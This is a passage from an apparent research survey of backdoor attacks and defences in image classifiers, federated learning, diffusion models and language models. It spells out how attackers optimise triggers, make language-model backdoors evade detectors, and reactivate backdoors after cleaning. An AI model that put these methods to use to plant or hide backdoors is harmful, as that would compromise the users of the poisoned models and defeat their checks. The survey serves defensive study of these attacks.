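*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stand-in model in an attack that keeps every label correct. A person checking a dataset may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, but a stop sign with faint noise and the correct label looks normal. Correct labels also make the attack harder, because a model can learn the class from the image and ignore the noise. Under this restriction, the BadNets patch worked on only 5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

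The attacker trains two networks in turn: a generator that makes faint noise for each image, and the stand-in classifier f. The classifier trains on a dataset in which some images of the target class carry the noise, just as the victim's will. The generator then adjusts its noise to suit the updated classifier. For an image with true class y, it minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · size of the noise + μ · loss(h(x′), y)

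where x′ is the image with the noise, t is the target class, and h is a separate classifier that has seen only clean data. The first two terms measure efficacy and fidelity loss. The last term is low when the clean classifier still gives the image its correct class, so it penalises noise that would fool any network.

Without the last term, the attack succeeded on 94.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images when the training data was poisoned and 91.3% when it wasn't. The generator had found an ordinary adversarial change, and the backdoor added almost nothing. With the term, the attack succeeded on 97.7% with poisoned data and 6.6% with clean data. Any study of an optimised trigger needs to test it on a model trained on clean data too, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

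The table shows attack success rates in percent for victims who used the same network design as the stand-in and for victims who used a different design.

| Dataset | Same design | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 83.8 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 23.1 |
| CelebA faces | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

MobileNetV2, VGG13 and the stand-ins are all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and the attack lost little effectiveness when it moved between them. It failed on most images only against the transformer trained on the ImageNet subset. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the subset's 13,000 training images were too few to train a transformer. However, that transformer classified 81.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the one trained on CIFAR-10, where the attack worked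 well. The small dataset could still explain the failure, because it contained only about 650 poisoned images, compared with 2,500 in CIFAR-10.

The attack needs far less poison when the stand-in matches the victim's model. With slightly stronger noise, 25 poisoned images gave a 72.3% success rate on CIFAR-10. Narcissus, which tunes one noise pattern against a clean stand-in, reached 47.9% with the same number of images. The two attacks differ in more than joint optimisation, so a better comparison is with Huynh and colleagues' own generator trained against a fixed, clean classifier. Training the generator and the stand-in alternately gave higher success, particularly when the noise was faint. Joint optimisation can therefore help even when the attacker discards the weights it produced.

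The poisoned models passed Neural Cleanse, with anomaly indices of about 1.5 to 1.6. But a detector that looks for unnaturally fine patterns in images caught every triggered image from an early version of the attack. To evade this detector, Huynh and colleagues restricted the generator to broader patterns and blurred the result slightly, which lowered the detection rate to between 16% and 34%.

### Scoring a trigger by the model it would produce

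In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also use a stand-in, but search for the trigger without gradients. Their trigger slightly changes the strength of a few broad patterns of light and dark across the whole image. Broad patterns survive compression and blurring better than fine ones. Unlike in COMBAT, the attacker relabels the poisoned images as the target class.

The attacker scores a trigger by briefly training the stand-in on images that carry it, measuring the loss on clean and triggered images, and restoring the old weights before testing the next trigger. This reverses the nesting in LIRA's problem, because the attacker judges a trigger by the model that results from training on it. The method suits an attacker who controls only the data, but a brief training run gives only a rough estimate of what the victim's full run will produce.

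The attacker has two further goals, a small trigger and broad patterns. The search keeps a population of triggers, combines and randomly alters them, and discards the worst. One trigger beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. For example, if one trigger has size 0.4 and fails on 1% of images, and another has size 0.2 and fails on 5%, neither beats the other, so both can stay. When too many remain, the search keeps those closest to a compromise the attacker specified.

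This method needs no penalty weights, which are hard to set. On CIFAR-10, Liu, Qiao and colleagues varied the relative weights on attack loss and trigger size in an ordinary objective. Most settings gave a trigger that was either too weak or too large. Triggers switched from one to the other within a narrow range of penalty weights, where repeated runs also gave very different results. This fits the earlier point that penalty weights may not reach every compromise. However, the comparison attack updated the trigger before it trained the model's weights, so the test doesn't show that many rounds of alternation would have the same problem.

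LADDER succeeded on at least 99% of triggered images across five datasets, and on 90% after compression and other common processing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues report that triggers performed consistently when the stand-in and the victim's model had different designs. Their claim covers convolutional networks, so it doesn't conflict with COMBAT's failure on a transformer.

### When many parties train one model

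In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants, who train it on their own data and return the changes. The server averages these changes and uses the result to update the shared model. An attacker who controls a participant has more power than someone who only contributes data, because they can see the shared model as it develops and return any change they like. They still can't set the final weights, because averaging with the other participants' changes dilutes theirs.

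Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, studied a system in which the server picks ten of 100 participants each round. An attacker who controls one participant for 100 rounds is picked about ten times and contributes a tenth of the average each time.

In this setting, optimising the trigger jointly with the attacker's own copy of the model transfers badly to the shared model. An earlier attack, CerP, does this while penalising local weights that move far from the shared model's. It worked on every triggered image in the local copy but on far fewer in the shared model, because the trigger was fitted to weights that only the attacker's copy had.

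In A3FL, the attacker instead tunes the trigger to the current shared model and to a hostile version of it, by minimising

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · loss(f*(x′), t)

where f is the shared model and f* is a copy that the attacker has trained to classify triggered images correctly. The attacker thus prepares for a server that knows the trigger and tries to remove it, which is a harsher test than most real servers would set. The attacker repeats the search when the server next selects the compromised participant, so the trigger follows the shared model as it changes. Pang and colleagues' argument for alternating doesn't carry over, because training f* raises the loss that the trigger search lowers.

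When the server limited the size of each participant's change, A3FL reached a success rate of 99.75% with one compromised participant, while four other attacks reached at most 13.9%. A3FL lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points across 12 ways of combining the participants' changes. With five compromised participants, its backdoor still worked on more than 80% of triggered images 1,000 rounds after the attacker had stopped, while the success rates of the other attacks soon fell below 50%.

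The hostile copy doesn't seem to explain A3FL's high success rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied λ against the same server, including setting it to zero, attack success changed by only half a percentage point. A more likely reason is that A3FL leaves out the strict limits on weights that CerP uses to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues blame such limits for the weakness of earlier attacks. The hostile copy may still make the backdoor last longer, but this comparison didn't measure that.

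Other federated attacks also fit the trigger to the model. *FTA* (2023) argues that a trigger chosen without regard to the model forces abnormal changes in some of the model's filters, which a defender can find and prune. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) re-optimises the trigger throughout training, because the pattern that best separates the hidden task from the normal one changes as the model does.

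A server can discard unusual changes, but this may ruin the model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a defence called Bulyan left the shared model with 39.6% accuracy even when nobody attacked it, compared with 92.3% for plain averaging. *Defending the Edge* (2025) describes a more selective defence, FeRA, which examines how each participant's model represents its inputs internally. FeRA cut A3FL's success rate from 92.5% to 1.3%, with the shared model at 84.3% accuracy, while the attack's success rate stayed at about 92% under two older defences. According to the paper, FeRA works because the network still represents triggered images differently from genuine members of the target class, which makes a compromised participant's representations vary less. A3FL's objective has no term for internal representations, so an attacker who adapted to FeRA might do better.

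### Why text triggers are harder to tune

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid image, but can't change text in such small steps. A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and there is no valid input halfway between one token and another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, far too many to try them all.

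Gradients can still help. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, e, and an attacker with the weights can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in those numbers. Following the gradient directly would almost always lead to numbers that match no real token. The attacker can instead use it to rank possible replacements, with the estimate

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · gradient

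and then run the model on the most promising ones. The check is necessary because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.

An attacker without the weights has to search by querying the model. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes TrojLLM, which optimises triggers for language models accessible to the attacker only through a public interface. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes BadPrompt, which generates triggers for a particular task and refines them with an adaptive algorithm. It also describes attacks that use a writing style as the trigger, so that no particular word reveals the backdoor.

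An attacker with access only to a public interface can't adjust the model's weights to suit the trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* also mentions an attack closer to joint optimisation, in which the attacker uses gradients to learn the trigger while fine-tuning the model.

### A trigger tuned with a prompt generator

In *Exposing Functional Fusion*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) optimise a trigger together with a network that produces prompts. Their attack, VIPER, targets vision transformers that classify images. The prompts are lists of numbers rather than words, and these numbers can vary smoothly, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient steps.

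The attacker publishes a small plug-in and claims that it improves an existing transformer. The plug-in reads the transformer's internal activity at several layers and adds prompts that steer the later layers. These prompts improve accuracy on clean images and make the transformer assign triggered images to the target class. The attacker alternates between optimising the trigger and optimising the plug-in's weights, and never changes the transformer. This attacker has less control than a supplier of a whole model, but fully controls the plug-in, which carries the backdoor.

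In the main analysis, the plug-in raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 91.4%, and the trigger worked every time. Just 0.27% of the plug-in's weights produced almost all of both effects. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the useful and hidden functions have fused, so that a defender can't remove one without losing the other.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The backdoor survived the pruning of 90% of the plug-in's weights, but over 94% of them were already close to zero, so pruning the smallest first would leave all the active ones in place. In another test, one round of fine-tuning on triggered images with random labels reduced attack success to zero and clean accuracy to 2.5%. But random labels could easily damage a model even if its backdoor and normal task were separate, and a real defender would use correct labels. The defender can also delete the plug-in, which removes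 the backdoor and lowers accuracy by about five points.

### A diffusion attack that tunes the trigger first

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In Truong and Le (2026), *TooBad*, the attacker wants the model to produce one chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains a trigger δ. Before changing the model, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises the average of

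‖a · target + b · noise − M(noise + δ)‖²

over different stages of the process. M(noise + δ) is the partly finished image that the clean model reaches from the triggered noise, while a and b set how much of the target picture should be visible by then. Limits on δ keep the triggered noise close to ordinary noise.

The trigger therefore pushes even a clean model towards the chosen picture, so the attacker needs to change the model less afterwards. COMBAT instead penalises triggers that work on a clean model. On CIFAR-10, TooBad succeeded more than 85% of the time with the trigger in 0.5% of the training data, while earlier attacks typically needed it in 10%. With the trigger in 5% of the data, TooBad's success rate reached nearly 100% after three to five passes through the data, while earlier attacks needed 30 to 50.

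Truong and Le freeze the trigger before they plant the backdoor, as in TrojanNN. Their results show how much a single round of tuning can achieve in a diffusion model, but not what joint optimisation would add.

### Detecting backdoors in language models

COMBAT, CerP and VIPER optimise the trigger and the model together, but all three attack image classifiers. Researchers have tested backdoor detectors for language models mainly on ordinary backdoors with fixed triggers. In some tests, the attacker also trains the model to evade detection but does not optimise the trigger along with it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well these detectors would work against a trigger optimised together with a language model.

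#### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

The large vocabulary also makes trigger inversion harder for defenders, who have to search the same space. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of this search by using the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples.

The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur, adds pieces of them to ordinary prompts, and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt gives the piece little attention, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner then tests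 whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and five of six that write insecure code when the trigger is present. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger. But the final test for the code backdoors checked specifically for security flaws, so a defender may need a separate test for each kind of harmful behaviour.

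The scanner benefits when altered versions of a trigger still activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response. GRASP removed this tolerance from image classifiers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a language model to ignore altered triggers too. Joint optimisation might also make the model leak less memorised text, because the trigger would keep changing and the model would see each version less often. This is a guess, since the scanner's tests used fixed triggers.

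Memorisation helps less when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner, not its full procedure.

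#### Features that different backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for internal activity that different backdoors have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and recorded which features changed most. In one model, five of these features appeared in at least two of three backdoors.

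These features partly controlled backdoors that the researchers had not used to choose them. One such backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another made the same model misbehave on 89% of prompts without a trigger. When the researchers instead planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing any one feature reduced its success by at most 42%. How an attacker changes the weights therefore seems to matter, and joint optimisation changes them in yet another way.

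Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on these kinds of features to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using only a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. On other backdoors in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, its AUC ranged from 0.60, which is not far from guessing, to 0.81. The classifier filters inputs rather than inspecting the model, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt.

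Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning worked better. It lowered the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor in one model from 95% to 3%, without the defender knowing the trigger. In another model, though, it barely weakened a backdoor that makes the model give harmful advice to users in a particular country, whose success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. The defender has to control the training, so this defence is useful against someone who contributes data.

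A feature that reveals a trigger may not help produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. An attacker could in principle disguise these features and leave the backdoor working.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for analysing the weights instead, because methods based on activity can miss threats unlike the examples they learned from. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, a direction taken from the difference in weights between a clean and a backdoored model had an AUC of only 0.25 to 0.63. But they tested it on backdoors other than the one it came from, so the result doesn't rule out a method that analyses each suspect model's own weights.

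#### Searching from the behaviour back to the trigger

A defender who can guess what a backdoor does may be able to use that guess to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows the harmful action and that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They search for a steering vector, a change to the model's internal activity that produces the action without the trigger, and compare it with known features to learn what it represents. The method recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

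*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares many detection methods on a common set of backdoors, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes how an attacker can build such an evasive backdoor by training the model to match a clean model's internal activity on poisoned examples. This resembles adding a detector's score to an image classifier's training objective, and it hides the backdoor by changing the weights. The attacker could also reduce the difference in activity by tuning the trigger, if the search over tokens was good enough to find a better one.

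## Defences that combine evidence or remove backdoors without finding them

A defender with two detectors can run both and compare their alarms. Suppose each catches 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, and their errors are independent. Acting on either alarm catches 84% of backdoors but wrongly flags almost 10% of clean cases. Acting only when both raise an alarm wrongly flags just 0.25% of clean cases but catches only 36% of backdoors. In joint inspection, the defender instead uses what one detector finds in the model to design the test of the input, which can produce evidence that neither detector gives alone.

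### Testing inputs with a recovered trigger

In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang and colleagues built a joint detector from the trigger search in Neural Cleanse and the blending test in STRIP. The defender takes five steps:

1. Run Neural Cleanse on the model to recover a candidate trigger.
2. Add the candidate to a clean image.
3. Blend this image with the incoming one in varying proportions.
4. Measure the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend, which is high when the model is uncertain.
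5. Calculate the standard deviation of these entropies, and reject the incoming image if it is low.

If the incoming image is clean, the model should confidently choose the target class when the candidate is strong and the image's real class when the candidate is weak. At strengths in between, the model is uncertain, so the entropy varies. If the incoming image carries the trigger, both images in the blend push the model towards the target class, so the entropy should stay low at every strength.

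This reasoning depends on how well the candidate matches the real trigger. The table shows each pattern's strength in a blend, as a percentage of its full strength, when both patterns are opaque.

| Incoming image | Candidate | Incoming image is 10% of blend | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | same as the trigger | trigger 100 | trigger 100 | trigger 100 |
| Triggered | in a different place | trigger 10, candidate 90 | trigger 50, candidate 50 | trigger 90, candidate 10 |
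| Clean | any | candidate 90 | candidate 50 | candidate 10 |

Pang and colleagues tested the detector on their joint attack, which they had tuned against both Neural Cleanse and STRIP. The detector did better than plain STRIP on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, but by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the improvement was smallest for small triggers. They suggest the attack is hard to detect because it changes the input and the model so little.

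The table points to a more specific reason. Tuning against STRIP trained the model to give uncertain predictions for triggers at half strength. If Neural Cleanse recovers a pattern in the wrong place, as it mostly did in the later TROJANZOO tests, a triggered image produces uncertain predictions in the middle of the range, as a clean one does. Repeating the experiment with the real trigger as the candidate would show how much poor recovery affects the result.

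Against TrojanNN, which the researchers had not tuned to evade either detector, plain STRIP did better than the combined version. Pang and colleagues suggest that having to balance two measures puts the combined detector at a disadvantage when the attacker has evaded neither. The blending method may explain the result more simply. If a trigger still works when it is weak, adding the candidate trigger to the blend makes the model choose the target class for clean incoming images too, at almost every proportion. The entropy for these clean images then varies little, and the detector confuses them with triggered images. Plain STRIP avoids this problem because it never adds a trigger to the blend.

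A defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, and might have to run both versions. The attacker in this test had also not tuned the model against the combined score, so the small improvement came from the defender choosing the test after the attack was fixed. An attacker who expected the combined test could add its score to the objective.

### Evading STRIP and meeting ABS

In TROJANZOO, Pang and colleagues also tested two detectors in sequence. They adapted the joint attack to STRIP and then inspected the model with ABS, which looks for neurons that can force one class. Before the adaptation, ABS found a small pattern that worked on every image for the real target class, and no comparable pattern for the other nine. Afterwards, it found small patterns for all ten classes, each working on 86% or 87% of images.

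To evade STRIP, the attacker trains the model on correctly labelled images containing faint copies of the trigger, so that blending disables the backdoor. This training closely resembles unlearning, in which a defender repairs a model by retraining it on correctly labelled triggered images. Pang and colleagues found that unlearning had the same side effect. After they unlearned a backdoor, ABS found small patterns for all ten classes that worked on about 94% of images. They conclude that adapting to STRIP makes a model more vulnerable to ABS, and that combining defences against triggered inputs with defences against backdoored models may work against adaptive attacks.

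The experiment supports using both detectors, but it is weaker evidence that evading one exposes the attack to the other. ABS had already detected the joint attack before the adaptation, and the attacker had not tried to hide from it. The comparison also has no clean model trained on the same faint triggers, so the new patterns could come from that training rather than from a backdoor. If all ten classes have equally small patterns, none stands out from the median, and a defender would have to judge the patterns by how often they work.

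None of these tests included an attack adapted to both STRIP and ABS. Attacks can evade each one separately, and when Pang and colleagues tuned their earlier attack against Neural Cleanse and STRIP together, both detectors' scores fell. An attacker might be able to do the same to STRIP and ABS. Both adaptations worked better with larger triggers, though, so the attacker would probably need a more visible one.

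### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Many model inspection methods give each class a score and look for an outlier. MMBD, for example, searches for the input that raises a class's output furthest above the next-highest class's. But some classes have such distinctive ordinary features that they score highly without a backdoor, which can cause a false alarm or hide the real target class.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this problem with a penalty that can be added to several existing detectors. The target class's score comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's ordinary features, while other classes' scores come only from their ordinary features. The defender uses about ten clean images per class to estimate which internal features the class normally relies on, then penalises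 the detector's search when it uses those features.

A linear model shows why it helps to restrict the search to directions at right angles to the ordinary part of each class's weights. Suppose the target class's weights have an ordinary part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 3 that responds to the trigger. The highest score an input of length 1 can reach for that class is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. A clean class with only an ordinary part, of length 12, can reach 12, so it looks more suspicious. With the restriction, the highest scores are 3 for the target class and 0 for the clean class.

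Of the 13 attacks Yang and colleagues tested, the input-aware attack by Nguyen and Tran was the closest to joint optimisation. The table shows, in percent, how often MMBD detected this attack and named the right target class, and how often the new version wrongly flagged clean models.

| Dataset | MMBD | MMBD with suppression | False alarms with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76 | 84 | 4 |
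| German traffic signs | 24 | 36 | 14 |
| Tiny ImageNet (40 classes) | 0 | 28 | 12 |

Suppression helped on all three datasets, but the detector still missed most of these attacks on the traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using as few triggered training images as they could while keeping the attack effective. Each figure comes from only ten models, each tested five times.

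Yang and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector with a trigger that resembles the target class. They chose dogs as the target and blended pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. At the strongest setting, triggered images resembled dogs inside the model almost as much as dogs resembled each other (0.64 compared with 0.67 on a similarity scale). The detector still caught the attack 90% of the time. However, they designed the trigger by hand and did not train the model to evade the detector.

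A simpler change to the training data reduced detection more. In a mixed-label attack, the attacker also puts the trigger on images from classes that the backdoor should not affect, and keeps their correct labels. This trains the model to respond to the trigger only on images from the chosen source class. For a patch that makes the model classify one CIFAR-10 class as another, detection fell from 96% to 70%, although the attacker had not tuned anything against the detector.

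### Reading only the final layer

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, inspect only a network's final layer, which turns internal features into a score for each class. A backdoor often enlarges or shifts the target class's weights in this layer, or raises its bias, a constant added to the class's score. These signs vary between attacks and network designs, so their scanner calculates up to 62 measures for each class, keeps the most useful ones for a given design and dataset, and compares them with the average for clean models.

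On the full benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the scanner caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model. The benchmark included two jointly trained attacks, the input-aware attack and LIRA, but not the co-optimisation attack by Pang and colleagues.

Of the 2,580 backdoored traffic-sign models, 258 used LIRA, and the scanner missed 41 models in all. It therefore caught at least 84% of the LIRA models, even if all 41 misses were among them. A similar calculation for CIFAR-10, using the results for each network design, gives a minimum of 58%. In a separate test, the scanner caught all 40 models altered by two bit-flipping attacks, one of which was the jointly optimised method by Bai and colleagues. Checking the weights alone can therefore catch jointly optimised backdoors when the attacker hasn't tried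 to hide them in the weights.

Yu and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. When the attacker kept the final weights of all classes close to their average, detection fell to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on the traffic signs. When the attacker copied the final layer from a clean model, froze it and planted the backdoor in the earlier layers, detection fell to 12% and 2.5%. The frozen layer reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and attack success by 8 to 9 points. An attacker who also tuned the trigger to suit the frozen layer might lose less of each, but the researchers did not test this.

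The method by Yang and colleagues may miss the frozen-layer attack. A clean final layer assigns an image to the target class only if the image's internal features resemble that class, so the attacker has to produce roughly the features that Yang and colleagues set their search to ignore. Evading one detector could therefore help to evade the other, although the dog-face results suggest that resemblance alone isn't always enough. Neither group tested the method against this attack.

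### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method can work even against the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed in 2022.

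The idea comes from 1980s research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. In the sum, u cancels out. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

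Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, and a customer wants a prediction for an input that may carry a trigger. The customer chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with that input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so an accurate model is probably right about both. The customer then calculates the prediction from the model's answers at those two points, without running the model on the suspicious input.

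For example, if the random points are 4 and 6 units away from the input and the model predicts 14 and 20, the prediction rises by 3 per unit and must be 2 at the input. The model might have predicted 50 if given the input directly. The customer repeats the calculation with other lines and takes the median, so a few bad estimates don't matter.

Small errors in the predictions grow when the customer extends the line. If both predictions in the example could be wrong by 0.1, the result could be wrong by 0.5. In the basic theorem, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of input features. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, though, and the customer needs no new labelled data. Training a new linear model would require a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features. This saving is essential because a customer who could train a new model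 would have no need to clean the old one.

A second method cleans the whole model when the correct answers follow a simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find the few patterns that matter most. Any accurate model must contain these patterns, whatever else the attacker has added. The defender then uses trusted data to measure each pattern's strength and builds a new model from those measurements.

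These guarantees require only that the suspect model be accurate, which the customer can check on a sample of labelled data. They hold even if the attacker chooses the trigger and the model to suit each other, whereas the defence by Christiano and colleagues works only if the trigger is chosen at random. With randomised smoothing, an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all the noisy copies of an input. The new method avoids this by querying the model on distant, ordinary inputs.

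The guarantees require the true answers to have a known, simple form and the customer to know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The class of a photograph is far from a linear function of its pixels, so the method can't yet clean an ordinary image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

### Backdoors that survive cleaning

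For image classifiers, defenders still rely on pruning and fine-tuning, and they usually judge the result by whether the original trigger stops working. But the trigger can stop working while most of the backdoor remains in the network.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor remains after cleaning. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in a backdoored model and compared their activity before and after cleaning. On their scale, a clean model scores 0 and the original backdoored model scores 1. Cleaned models still scored high even when the trigger almost never worked.

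Zhu and colleagues then looked for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again. This is the trigger step of joint optimisation, with the attacker tuning the trigger to suit the defender's changed weights while holding those weights fixed. An attacker without the cleaned weights can query the cleaned model, or clean a private copy of the backdoored model and tune the trigger on that. Zhu and colleagues report that reactivation worked across eight defences and nine attacks, including the input-aware attack.

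In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly cleaned models relearn a backdoor. They briefly retrained each model on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger. Attack success recovered by about 82% on average in models cleaned with ANP, a pruning method, and 85% in models cleaned with FST, a fine-tuning method. Models that had never been backdoored did not learn the backdoor from the same training. An attacker usually can't retrain a customer's model, so they also trained a generator to imitate the effect of retraining by making small changes to images. These changes reactivated the backdoors in cleaned models.

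The first version of this generator also fooled clean models, as COMBAT's did without its extra penalty. Min and colleagues added a similar penalty so that the generator would target the remains of the backdoor. Their experiments cover only attackers who poison training data, so they don't show how well a jointly optimised backdoor survives cleaning.

Min and colleagues found that backdoors came back far less easily when they cleaned the model by training it on inputs with the real trigger and correct labels. This moved the weights further from those of the backdoored model than other cleaning methods did. Defenders rarely have the real trigger, so the researchers developed a method that uses a recovered trigger to push the weights further away. This method made the backdoor harder to relearn and kept accuracy on clean inputs high.

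This result seems to conflict with the one from TROJANZOO because the two tests measure different things. Min and colleagues tested whether the old backdoor could return. In TROJANZOO, Pang and colleagues tested whether any small pattern could now control the model, and found that unlearning left such patterns for every class even when they used the original trigger. Cleaning might stop the old backdoor from returning but leave other patterns that control the model, so a defender should check for both.

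### Controls that don't depend on recognising a backdoor

A defender can also compare a suspect model with a trusted reference. This takes the fewest resources when the two should be identical. An operator worried about bit flips can keep a trusted copy of the weights and regularly compare the running model with it, which needs only storage and a little computing time. Any difference reveals tampering. If a supplier has fine-tuned a trusted base model, subtracting the base model's weights isolates the supplier's changes, but the defender still has to tell harmful changes from useful ones.

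When the suspect model comes from a separate training run, the defender may need many reference models. The scanner by Yu and colleagues checks a model in a millisecond, but they first trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to configure it. They also tested it without these models, by looking for outliers among models with the same design and training task. With three backdoored models in each group, the scanner caught 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean models. This avoids training reference models, but the defender needs a collection of similar models that are mostly clean.

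Knowing how a model was trained can rule out some kinds of backdoor. For example, Kaneko's guarantee that a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule holds only if the rule entered training through poisoned labels alone, so the defender has to know that the supplier didn't plant it in some other way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared two rules based on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When it was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn, the attack failed and the defender's reconstruction was no better than chance.

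Establishing this can be expensive. The supplier has to record the training data, the code and the random numbers, and may have to disclose trade secrets. A digital signature on the finished model proves who released it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier trained it honestly. To check the records fully, the customer would have to repeat the training, which costs about as much as the original run. To reconstruct a rule, defenders also have to collect triggered inputs, usually through deliberate testing or by investigating a past attack.

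Retraining from scratch discards the supplier's weights and any backdoor that exists only in them. It is the most expensive of these controls because the customer pays for the whole training run. Fine-tuning costs less but may leave a backdoor that a new trigger can activate. A customer who retrains must choose the code and the random numbers, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in the random starting weights. The training data has to be trustworthy too, or the new model may learn a backdoor from poisoned examples.
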